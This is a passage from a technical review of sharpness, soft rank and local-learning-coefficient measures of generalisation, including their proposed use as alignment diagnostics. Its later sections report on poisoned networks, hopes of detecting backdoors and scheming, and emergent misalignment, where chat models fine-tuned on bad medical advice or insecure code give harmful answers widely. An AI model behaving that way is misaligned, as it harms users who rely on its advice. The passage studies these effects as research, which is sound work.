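*Rényi Sharpness* tested the measure on ResNets and a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with both SGD and Adam. It also used the 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 fine-tuned CLIP models on which adaptive sharpness had failed. The paper reports that the measure had a strong and consistent Kendall correlation with the gap in loss in every collection, stronger than that of the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm, a PAC-Bayes measure or adaptive sharpness. The correlation also held when the researchers pooled ResNets trained with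 different data augmentation, which had removed the correlation for adaptive sharpness.

This is the broadest set of models on which any of the revised measures has succeeded, but the test favoured the measure. For each comparison, the researchers tried about 30 orders and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They similarly chose the best of 13 perturbation sizes for the baselines, ordinary and adaptive sharpness. Chance alone would rarely produce a tau above 0.2 among the roughly 90 networks in a typical CIFAR collection, so choosing the best order can't account for a strong correlation, but it can exaggerate one. The researchers suggest a rule for choosing the order in advance, based on whether the larger eigenvalues form separate clusters. The rule agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They also find that orders of 0.5 and 1.5 work well across tasks, so a fair test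 would fix one of these before looking at new models.

The networks were also trained for a fixed number of passes rather than to a common loss, so differences in how closely they fitted the training data could contribute to the correlation. The 2019 study was designed to avoid this problem.

The theory gives less support than the experiments. The paper proves two bounds that fall as the spectrum becomes more even. But the second bound uses a divergence that grows with the determinant of the Hessian, and at a fixed trace the determinant is largest when the eigenvalues are equal. In the invented example, the determinant is 256 for the even spectrum and 13 for the uneven one. The bound's constants have to offset this difference, so it is hard to see how the theorem explains the correlation. The divergence would suggest that the logarithm of the determinant correlates positively with the gap,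 but in the paper's own experiments the correlation was negative, with coefficients from −0.20 to −0.61.

A training method based on the measure gave slightly higher accuracy than other versions of SAM. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 reached 75.7% with this method, 75.2% with a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness, 74.9% with SAM and 72.6% with SGD. To save computation, the method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients and perturbs the weights along the gradient, as SAM does. It differs from SAM only in the length of the perturbation, so the improvement is weak evidence that an even spectrum matters.

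### Evidence for soft rank

Soft rank has a clearer theoretical basis. For large training sets, a classical result gives the expected gap in the regularised loss as approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(C(H+cI)^{-1}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ describes how much the gradients vary between examples. Shoham and colleagues show that $C$ equals $H$ if the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities are correct on average, and if its errors and confidence are unrelated to how its outputs respond to the weights. The expected gap is then the soft rank divided by $n$. Roughly speaking, each direction that the data determine adds $1/n$ to the gap.

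Overfitted networks are rarely calibrated, and when they aren't, the soft rank has to be multiplied by the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. This ratio is close to zero on training images that the network confidently labels correctly, but can be very large on new images that it confidently labels wrongly. The ratio on new images therefore can't be estimated from the training data.

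Shoham and colleagues tested three small networks, with one to three layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied the training-set size, weight decay, batch size and learning rate, and used the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and the gap in loss.

| Measure | Tau |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Logarithm of the determinant, regularised by weight decay | 0.82 |
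| Soft rank, cheaper layer-by-layer approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

A tau of 0.84 means that 92% of pairs were in the right order. As the theory predicts, the correlation weakened as networks overfitted more. This is a serious limitation because many modern networks fit their training data almost perfectly.

The high score may also be partly due to the choice of networks. They differed in dataset and training-set size, which can have a large effect on the gap, so a measure could do well by separating easy datasets from hard ones. The formula also includes the weight-decay coefficient. Raising it lowers the soft rank even if the Hessian stays the same, and often reduces the gap too. A test within one dataset at a fixed weight decay would show how much the curvature itself contributes.

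Rescaling the layers changes the soft rank when $c$ is fixed. Shoham and colleagues reply that it also changes the weight-decay penalty, so a rescaled network is generally no longer at a minimum of the penalised loss. They add that as $c$ approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling can't change. This answer is reasonable for networks trained to a minimum with weight decay, but it doesn't make the measure comparable between networks trained with different penalties.

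### Tests the revised measures have passed

The table compares the measures on the tests that earlier measures failed. A dash means the experiments described above give no result. "Proposers" in the last column means the experiments came from the researchers who developed the measure, so they don't count as independent replication. The table omits geodesic sharpness, which was designed for the symmetries of attention, because the direction of its correlation changes between collections.

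| Measure | Invariance | Change of optimiser | Worst case | Shifted data | Large models | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-perturbation trace with function norm | Rescaling: yes. Output scale: no | 6.6% contradicted with SGD and AdamW pooled | 31.3% contradicted for WideResNet without normalisation | – | CIFAR networks only | Proposers |
| Marginal-likelihood bound | Yes, depends only on functions | Cannot respond | – | – | Up to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Proposers |
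| Prior probability of the learned function | Yes | Correlation survived | – | – | – | Proposers |
| Rényi sharpness | Rescaling of whole layers only | Strong correlation with SGD and Adam pooled | – | – | ImageNet transformers and CLIP | Proposers |
| Soft rank | Only as weight decay approaches zero | Adam only | – | – | Small networks only | Proposers |

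## The local learning coefficient as an alignment diagnostic

Researchers built most of the measures above to predict the generalisation gap. Some alignment researchers want to use the local learning coefficient (LLC) for a harder task, finding out what a model has learned from its training data. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry. Unlike ordinary flatness measures, the LLC stays the same when a network is reparameterised. Estimates of the LLC only partly share this property, though, and most of the evidence that the LLC is useful concerns behaviour researchers already knew about.

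### Measuring volume instead of curvature

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights changes the predictions to first order. Otherwise it is singular. Neural networks are singular because many weight settings compute the same function. The Hessian then has zero eigenvalues, and curvature alone can't show how many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

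The LLC describes how quickly the supply of such weights runs out. Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss on new data, $w^*$ a local minimum of it, and $V(\epsilon)$ the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in all the examples here.

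If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ while $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The volume of this region is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. The second derivative of $w^4$ is zero at the minimum, so the Hessian there is the same as for a weight that has no effect on the loss, even though such a weight would add nothing to the LLC. In a regular model with $d$ weights, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is an ellipsoid whose $d$ widths shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the LLC is $d/2$.

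| Loss | Hessian at the minimum | Volume shrinks like | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | 200 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at (1, 1) | trace 4 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at (0.1, 10) | trace about 200 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| Regular model with $d$ weights | no zero eigenvalues | $\epsilon^{d/2}$ | $d/2$ |

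Making a valley 100 times steeper changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent, so the LLC does not measure sharpness in the usual sense. The same is true of rescaling layers, because any smooth and reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also explain the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed excess loss $\epsilon$ is halved, which resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description length. For the loss $w^2$, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume of allowed weights by $\sqrt{2}$, so specifying them takes half a bit more.

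### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$ and, after $n$ examples with average loss $L_n(w)$, gives each setting a weight proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The total weight of the region around a solution determines the solution's posterior probability. Weights whose loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum count for less by a factor of $e^{-n\epsilon}$, so the volume law makes the total proportional to

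$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\epsilon}\,\epsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\epsilon \;\propto\; n^{-\lambda}$$

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight. Including the loss at the minimum and the multiplicity, Watanabe's formula for it is

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. Suppose two solutions fit 50,000 examples equally well and have LLCs of 10 and 12. Ignoring constant factors, the first is $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion, times as probable as the second. But if the first solution's average loss were higher by more than about 0.0004, the difference in $nL_n$ would outweigh this advantage.

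The LLC is also directly linked to performance, because a Bayesian learner with a lot of data has an expected loss on new data about $\lambda/n$ above the lowest possible loss. Shirodkar (2026) explains in *Measuring Dead Directions* that the difference between loss on new data and training loss depends on another quantity, the singular fluctuation $\nu$. This difference is about $2\nu/n$. In regular models $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, but in neural networks they can differ, so even within the theory the LLC does not determine the generalisation gap.

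None of these theorems is about gradient descent, which returns a single set of weights after training on a fixed dataset. Wang and Murfet assume that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours. They cite some supporting evidence but call this assumption "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, is sceptical of the theory's significance, especially for explaining generalisation. The free-energy formula shows why this doubt is reasonable. With enough data, the learner rejects a solution that is wrong about new inputs, whatever its LLC, because that solution's loss term grows in proportion to $n$. With less data, a memorising solution and a correct one can both fit perfectly, and the learner then favours the one with the lower LLC. The formula does not guarantee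 that this is the correct one. If the memorising solution had the LLC of 10 in the example above, the learner would prefer it by the same 2.5 billion to one.

Which functions have low LLCs depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions. To explain why networks generalise, the theory must therefore also explain why real architectures give low LLCs to functions that suit real data. The function prior, which Valle-Pérez and Louis used for their bound, addresses the architecture's bias towards certain functions more directly and at finite data.

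*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* accepted a gap between what most people want explained and what the theory currently covers. His examples include generalisation from finite samples and double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow. Foré agreed that Skalse's preferred explanation is closer to deep learning practice, but replied that it is also a theory of singular models and that researchers could still look for connections between it and the learning coefficient.

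In another, more confident reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the writer felt that the theory had already removed enough of the mystery, but hoped others would work out the remaining mathematical points. The writer also pointed out that relating the theory to test error assumes some connection between gradient descent and the posterior, and involves the singular fluctuation as well as the learning coefficient. The replies thus defend the theory more as a research programme than as a finished explanation of generalisation.

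A separate critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorems but objects to using them at finite data. The approximation's error could be exponentially large in the number of weights. The theorems also require the singularity to be exact. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But until $\epsilon$ falls below about $10^{-8}$, the volume shrinks almost as it does for $w^4$. A learner with $n$ examples is sensitive to losses of roughly $1/n$, so the LLC of 1/2 would describe it only if it had well over 100 million examples.

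### The estimator

Exact LLCs are known for very few networks. Kurumadani (2026) notes in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that broadly applicable formulas are largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer. Most studies therefore use an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced, which samples weights near those of the trained network and measures how much the loss rises.

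If the volume law holds, and the sampler gives each weight setting a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, the average rise in loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler is biased towards low losses, and theory suggests making it proportional to $1/\ln n$. With $n = 50{,}000$ examples and $\beta = 1/\ln n$, an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimated local learning coefficient of about 92.

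Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, describe the usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch.
3. Move the weights by
$$-\tfrac{s}{2}\big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w - w^*)\big) + \sqrt{s}\,\eta$$
where $s$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the strength of a pull back towards $w^*$, and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise.
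4. Repeat, discard the early steps, average the batch losses and apply the formula for $\hat{\lambda}$.

A researcher has to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$, $s$, the batch size and the number of steps. There is no general proof that the sampler converges for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual proofs rely on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units.

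They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact LLCs are known. Every sampler could reach an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the standard sampler's runs diverged at those step sizes. The standard sampler also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. Two samplers that adapt the step for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ordered networks by LLC more reliably, although they overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions. In tests on a small language model, where no exact value is available, the standard sampler could return plausible but wrong estimates without obvious warning.

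### Rescaling and the choice of optimiser

The LLC's invariance does not fully carry over to the estimate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive what the estimator returns when the loss is quadratic with curvatures $\mu_i$. In the notation used here, it is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

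This is half the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues proposed, with $\gamma/(n\beta)$ in place of the weight-decay coefficient. Like the soft rank, this count of curved directions becomes invariant to rescaling only when $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is small compared with the curvatures. For the two equivalent settings of the two-weight network, the formula gives:

| $n\beta/\gamma$ | Estimate at (1, 1) | Estimate at (0.1, 10) |
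|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A weaker pull brings the two estimates closer together but lets the sampler move far from the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on the samples. They also found no natural cut-off between constrained and free directions, so lowering the temperature kept adding directions to the count. An LLC estimate for a large model therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

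Near the trained weights of Pythia-1B, curvature accounted for almost all of the LLC estimate. At one representative setting, the leading correction to the quadratic formula was typically 0.03% of the estimate. The main theoretical reason to prefer the LLC to curvature is that it detects what the Hessian misses in cases such as $w^4$. That advantage hardly showed in this model within the region where predictions stayed the same.

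The choice of optimiser also makes a large difference. Shirodkar used seven optimisers to train small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, until the models answered 98–100% of validation examples correctly. The figures below are median estimates from three seeds. For each estimate, the sampler varied only the weights of the attention block or only those of the MLP, the fully connected part of the transformer.

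| Optimiser | LLC estimate, MLP | LLC estimate, attention |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 624 |
| AdamW | 23 | 352 |
| AdamW, matched hyperparameters | 55 | 634 |
| Muon | 17 | 175 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 146 |
| Symmetry-adjusted Muon | 66 | 207 |
| Symmetry-adjusted Adam | 0.4 | 230 |

For the MLP, the LLC estimate under SGD is 33 times the estimate under AdamW, although the networks are about equally accurate. As a predictor of accuracy, the LLC therefore has the fault that Zhang and Louis found in the path norm. But the estimates come from different networks, so the differences may be real. In the last row, for example, the MLP's input had collapsed to a constant, so an estimate near zero is correct. A diagnostic of internal structure should respond to such a change even when accuracy stays the same. Because of this sensitivity, however, a high or low value means little without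 a comparison network trained in the same way.

The sampler also needed tuning for each model, and even then only 11 of a related set of 18 checkpoints gave positive estimates that passed the convergence check. A true LLC can't be negative, and a negative estimate usually means that the sampler reached weights with a lower loss than the trained ones. A curvature formula that takes less compute, much like the soft rank, ranked the seven optimisers similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 for the MLP and 0.79 for attention.

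### The alignment claim

The main proponents of the LLC in alignment are Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who founded the research nonprofit Timaeus. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland described the theory's role as predicting how AI systems learn and generalise by "relating data to internal structures within models". Wang and Murfet write that this would matter for alignment because "models with identical performance on evaluations may generalize differently out of distribution". If training data leave traces in the geometry around a model's weights, measuring that geometry might show which kind of generalisation to expect.

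In its first progress report, Timaeus said it was still an open question whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. In its review of 2024, it said it had verified key predictions and scaled the main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Its founders have since joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to start Resolution, which aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

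A measure that changes when a known behaviour appears can be a useful research tool, but developers would rely on an alignment diagnostic to reveal behaviour that their tests have missed.

### Training stages, attention heads and grokking

In 2024, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of small transformers. According to Kurumadani's summary, changes in the LLC marked developmental stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the model's computation and behaviour. Carroll, one of the researchers, says the method can find these stages without being designed for a particular model or dataset. It can therefore indicate when to look for a change, but the researchers used other methods to identify what had changed.

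A later study by the Timaeus group estimated a separate LLC for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that this approach has been useful in language models with up to 100 million parameters. The approach distinguished heads with different roles, but researchers already understood the mechanisms of the models it was tested on.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC through grokking, or delayed generalisation, in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved. The Hessian trace followed almost the same path until grokking ended, then began to rise while the LLC kept falling, although accuracy had stopped changing. The two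 measures evidently capture different things, but the LLC gave little advantage over the Hessian trace in detecting the change in generalisation.

Their formulas also show that comparing LLCs across networks can be misleading. For a network with $K$ hidden units that has learned addition modulo $p$, the predicted LLC is $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$. With $p = 53$, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 units doubles the predicted LLC from 40,448 to 80,896. In the experiments, the final LLC also grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width generalised.

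The formulas also don't establish that generalising solutions have lower LLCs than memorising ones. The predicted LLC for the memorising solution is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$, or 27,136 at a width of 1,024, which is well below the figure for the generalising one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, and a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has. The claim that grokking moves a network to a lower LLC therefore depends on the measured curves.

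### Billion-parameter models and a known circuit

Other researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. These studies show that the computations are feasible at that scale, but Ji and colleagues point out that the researchers had no independently identified mechanism to check the results against.

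They ran such a check on Pythia-1B, using the task of choosing the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They removed or altered parts of the model, watched the effect on its predictions, and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs among its 144 components. They then compared this circuit with the geometry at 154 points in training.

In the finished model, a component's LLC estimate had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing it. On natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The next table shows how well changes in three geometric quantities during training tracked changes in the effect of removing the same component and in the median effect across the whole model. The figures are median rank correlations, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training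 step.

| Quantity | Same component | Whole-model trend |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to changes in the component's weights (Fisher trace) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions (closest to the LLC) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The first quantity mostly reflected a trend that all the components shared. The second was more specific to each component, but its correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions. The third quantity did far better, but it is close to a small-scale version of the removal test.

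This test is the most demanding check of the LLC against a known mechanism, and its results are mixed. It covers one model and one artificial task, and the researchers knew the circuit beforehand. The weak correlation inside the circuit and the drop on natural text are both evidence against using the LLC to find unknown mechanisms in a large model.

### Susceptibilities and predictions tested by retraining

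A single LLC can't show which training data shaped a component. For that, the Timaeus researchers use susceptibilities, which measure how the geometry would respond to a small change in the data. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, Wang and Murfet define

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The covariance is taken over weights sampled near the trained ones. $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the component's weights vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. A positive susceptibility means that giving the token more weight in training would increase $\phi_C$, and so raise the component's LLC estimate. In Pythia-14M, half of the groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities matched features that a different interpretability method had found in Pythia-70M. This agreement between the two methods is encouraging,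 but it doesn't show that susceptibilities predict behaviour.

Wang and Murfet did make predictions and then train new models to test them. In one experiment, they used susceptibilities to select tokens linked to the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. They then trained 16 transformers with 3 million parameters, multiplying the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Removing the tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them more weight made it form sooner. The result confirms the prediction, but anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that training less on repeated phrases would weaken it.

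Their second experiment is the strongest evidence for the approach. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(". A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the parentheses, and only the omitted sequences could show which rule it had learned.

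Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models and looked for training sequences that affected the LLCs of the two solutions differently. Correct sequences with two closing parentheses added to them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and push training towards counting. Another kind, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, should push training towards nesting. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the data doesn't directly show how to classify the omitted sequences. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

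| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| More sequences with extra closing parentheses | towards counting | 0.4% |
| More sequences with nearly equal counts | towards nesting | 49.7% |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and the first was very large. The prediction was about how new models would behave on inputs unlike their training data. The result also supports the hypothesis that gradient descent favours solutions with lower LLCs.

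The explanation was only half right, though. The first change raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended. The second was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered both LLCs, the nesting solution's more than the counting solution's. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

The researchers also needed examples of both solutions to choose the new data, so they began with models whose behaviour on the omitted sequences was already known. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can help steer which of two known rules a group of models learns. It did not test the harder problem facing a developer who has one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

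## Flatness and volume measures applied to safety behaviour

Around 2022, before most of the work on the LLC, writers on alignment forums often argued that solutions in broad basins of the loss were simpler, and that training favoured them because such basins take up more of the weight space. A commenter on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) wrote that, if this were right, flatness might help researchers tell whether training tends to find deceptive policies. Researchers have since measured the volume around trained networks and the geometry around chat models that fine-tuning makes unsafe. Most of these measurements describe behaviour that was already known, and the few forecasts are weak.

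### From output gradients to flat directions

Hebbar argued that flat basins come from information that a network throws away. Take a network with $N$ weights $w$ and a single output $f(w,x)$, trained on $k$ examples with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(w,x_i)-y_i)^2$. Let $g_i = \nabla_w f(w,x_i)$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$. Differentiating the loss twice gives

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i g_i^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(f(w,x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_w^2 f(w,x_i)$$

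If the network fits every example exactly, the second sum is zero. The curvature in a direction $v$ is then $\sum_i (g_i \cdot v)^2$, which is zero if and only if $v$ is perpendicular to every $g_i$. The $k$ gradients span at most $k$ directions, so at least $N-k$ directions have no curvature, and more do if some gradients are linear combinations of others.

That can happen when two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, because their gradients can then differ only for earlier weights. When a ReLU unit outputs zero, the gradients of the weights that feed it are also zero.

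An invented network, $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx+c)+d$, shows the effect. It has two training inputs, 1 and 2, and the target for both is 1.

| Weights $(a,b,c,d)$ | Gradient at $x=1$ | Gradient at $x=2$ | Flat directions | Hessian trace | Output at $x=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,0,1)$ | $(0,0,0,1)$ | $(0,0,0,1)$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| $(1,0,1,0)$ | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $(1,2,1,1)$ | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The first network is flatter because its hidden unit is off for both training inputs. But the second computes the simpler function, since its output is 1 everywhere, while the first network's output rises for negative inputs. Flatness here reflects which information in the training inputs doesn't affect the network's output, and this is weak evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

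### Why interest in basin broadness declined

Hebbar's own early experiments didn't support the idea that training favours flatter solutions. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of flat directions poorly predicted which solution training found. Networks with more spare weights were less likely to find solutions with extra flat directions, yet they generalised more consistently.

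The derivation's simple form of $H$ assumes squared error, as a commenter pointed out. With other losses, an extra matrix appears between the gradients. Cross-entropy also never quite reaches its minimum, so the second sum doesn't vanish completely. The set of perfect solutions usually extends to infinity too, so its literal volume is meaningless, much as Dinh and colleagues had found for ReLU networks. Hebbar suggested weighting the volume by the distribution of the network's starting weights.

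The forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* examines what each part of the same Hessian expansion contributes. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs only reflect how far the outputs are from their targets. The output gradients matter for generalisation, but researchers can study them without the Hessian. Their inner products $g_i \cdot g_j$ form the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling how networks generalise. A small training step on example $i$ changes the output on example $j$ in proportion to $g_i \cdot g_j$, even when example $j$ is not in the training set. By contrast, the Hessian of the training loss at a perfect fit contains only the gradients for the training inputs. The post expresses no strong view on how important the second-derivative term is.

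A supporter of singular learning theory replied that the broad-basin intuition is "broadly correct" but needs heavy caveats, because second derivatives miss the differences that the local learning coefficient (LLC) is meant to capture.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the neighbourhood of a trained network where predictions stay almost the same. This probability is the neighbourhood's volume, weighted by the initialisation distribution. In most of their experiments, a point is in the neighbourhood if the average KL divergence from the trained network's predictions stays below 0.01 nats all along the straight line from the trained weights to that point. For Pythia-31M, a language model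 with 31 million weights, the estimate is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The estimate covers only one neighbourhood, so it can leave out other weights that compute the same function, which the function prior includes.

The basic method picks a random direction $u$ and searches for the distance $r(u)$ to the boundary at which the predictions change too much. With $n$ weights, the unweighted volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^n$. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the boundary is 1% further away contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. A few directions with very large $r(u)$ determine the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the basic estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

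Importance sampling chooses long directions more often and then corrects for this bias. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1, which stretches it towards flatter directions, and then divide $r^n$ by $\lVert Pu \rVert^n$. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipse with half-widths of 10 and 0.1, and therefore an area of $\pi$. The basic method, using a single direction at 45 degrees, estimates the area as only $0.02\pi$. If $P$ stretches the first axis by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by the same factor, every direction gives exactly $\pi$.

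For large networks, they build $P$ from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. The estimator is correct on average and never negative, so the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-m}$. They can therefore treat the largest estimate as the most accurate, although they don't know how far below the true volume it is.

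### Poisoned networks and hidden behaviour

To test whether volume reflects generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of a 3.4-million-weight image network on CIFAR-10. For one, they added a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate "poison" set. Both networks fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Scherlis and Belrose also found this difference in volume when they measured KL divergence only on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This is the most promising result for finding hidden behaviour, because the measurement didn't use the poisoned data.

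The order changed during training, though. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged strongly. Volume tends to fall in ordinary training too, as a network learns more, so a low value doesn't by itself indicate a problem. The test required a normal network trained in the same way for comparison.

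Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates can eventually help detect scheming, backdoors (behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and other hidden behaviour. They also suggest measuring volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, to see how hard a language model is "thinking" about them, but they tested neither proposal.

Weighting by the starting distribution keeps the volume finite, but rescaling can still change it, because rescaling changes the neighbourhood's shape and moves it to a region with a different starting probability. The experiments didn't test rescaled copies or compare training optimisers. For small KL limits, the volume grew almost exactly as it would in a quadratic valley, so the estimate mostly reflects curvature, as it did in the tests of the LLC on Pythia-1B.

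### General and narrow solutions in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a chat model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The paper also showed that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1 can produce the effect. A LoRA adapter leaves a model's weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, and its rank limits how complex the change can be.

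Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour become generally misaligned when learning only the narrow behaviour would fit the data. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data didn't limit the bad behaviour to medicine. The model was still generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and when they added enough good advice to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

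The researchers obtained a narrow solution by penalising any change in the model's predictions on other topics. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers then compared general and narrow solutions as a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24.

- **Loss per unit of norm.** They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solutions' lowest loss.
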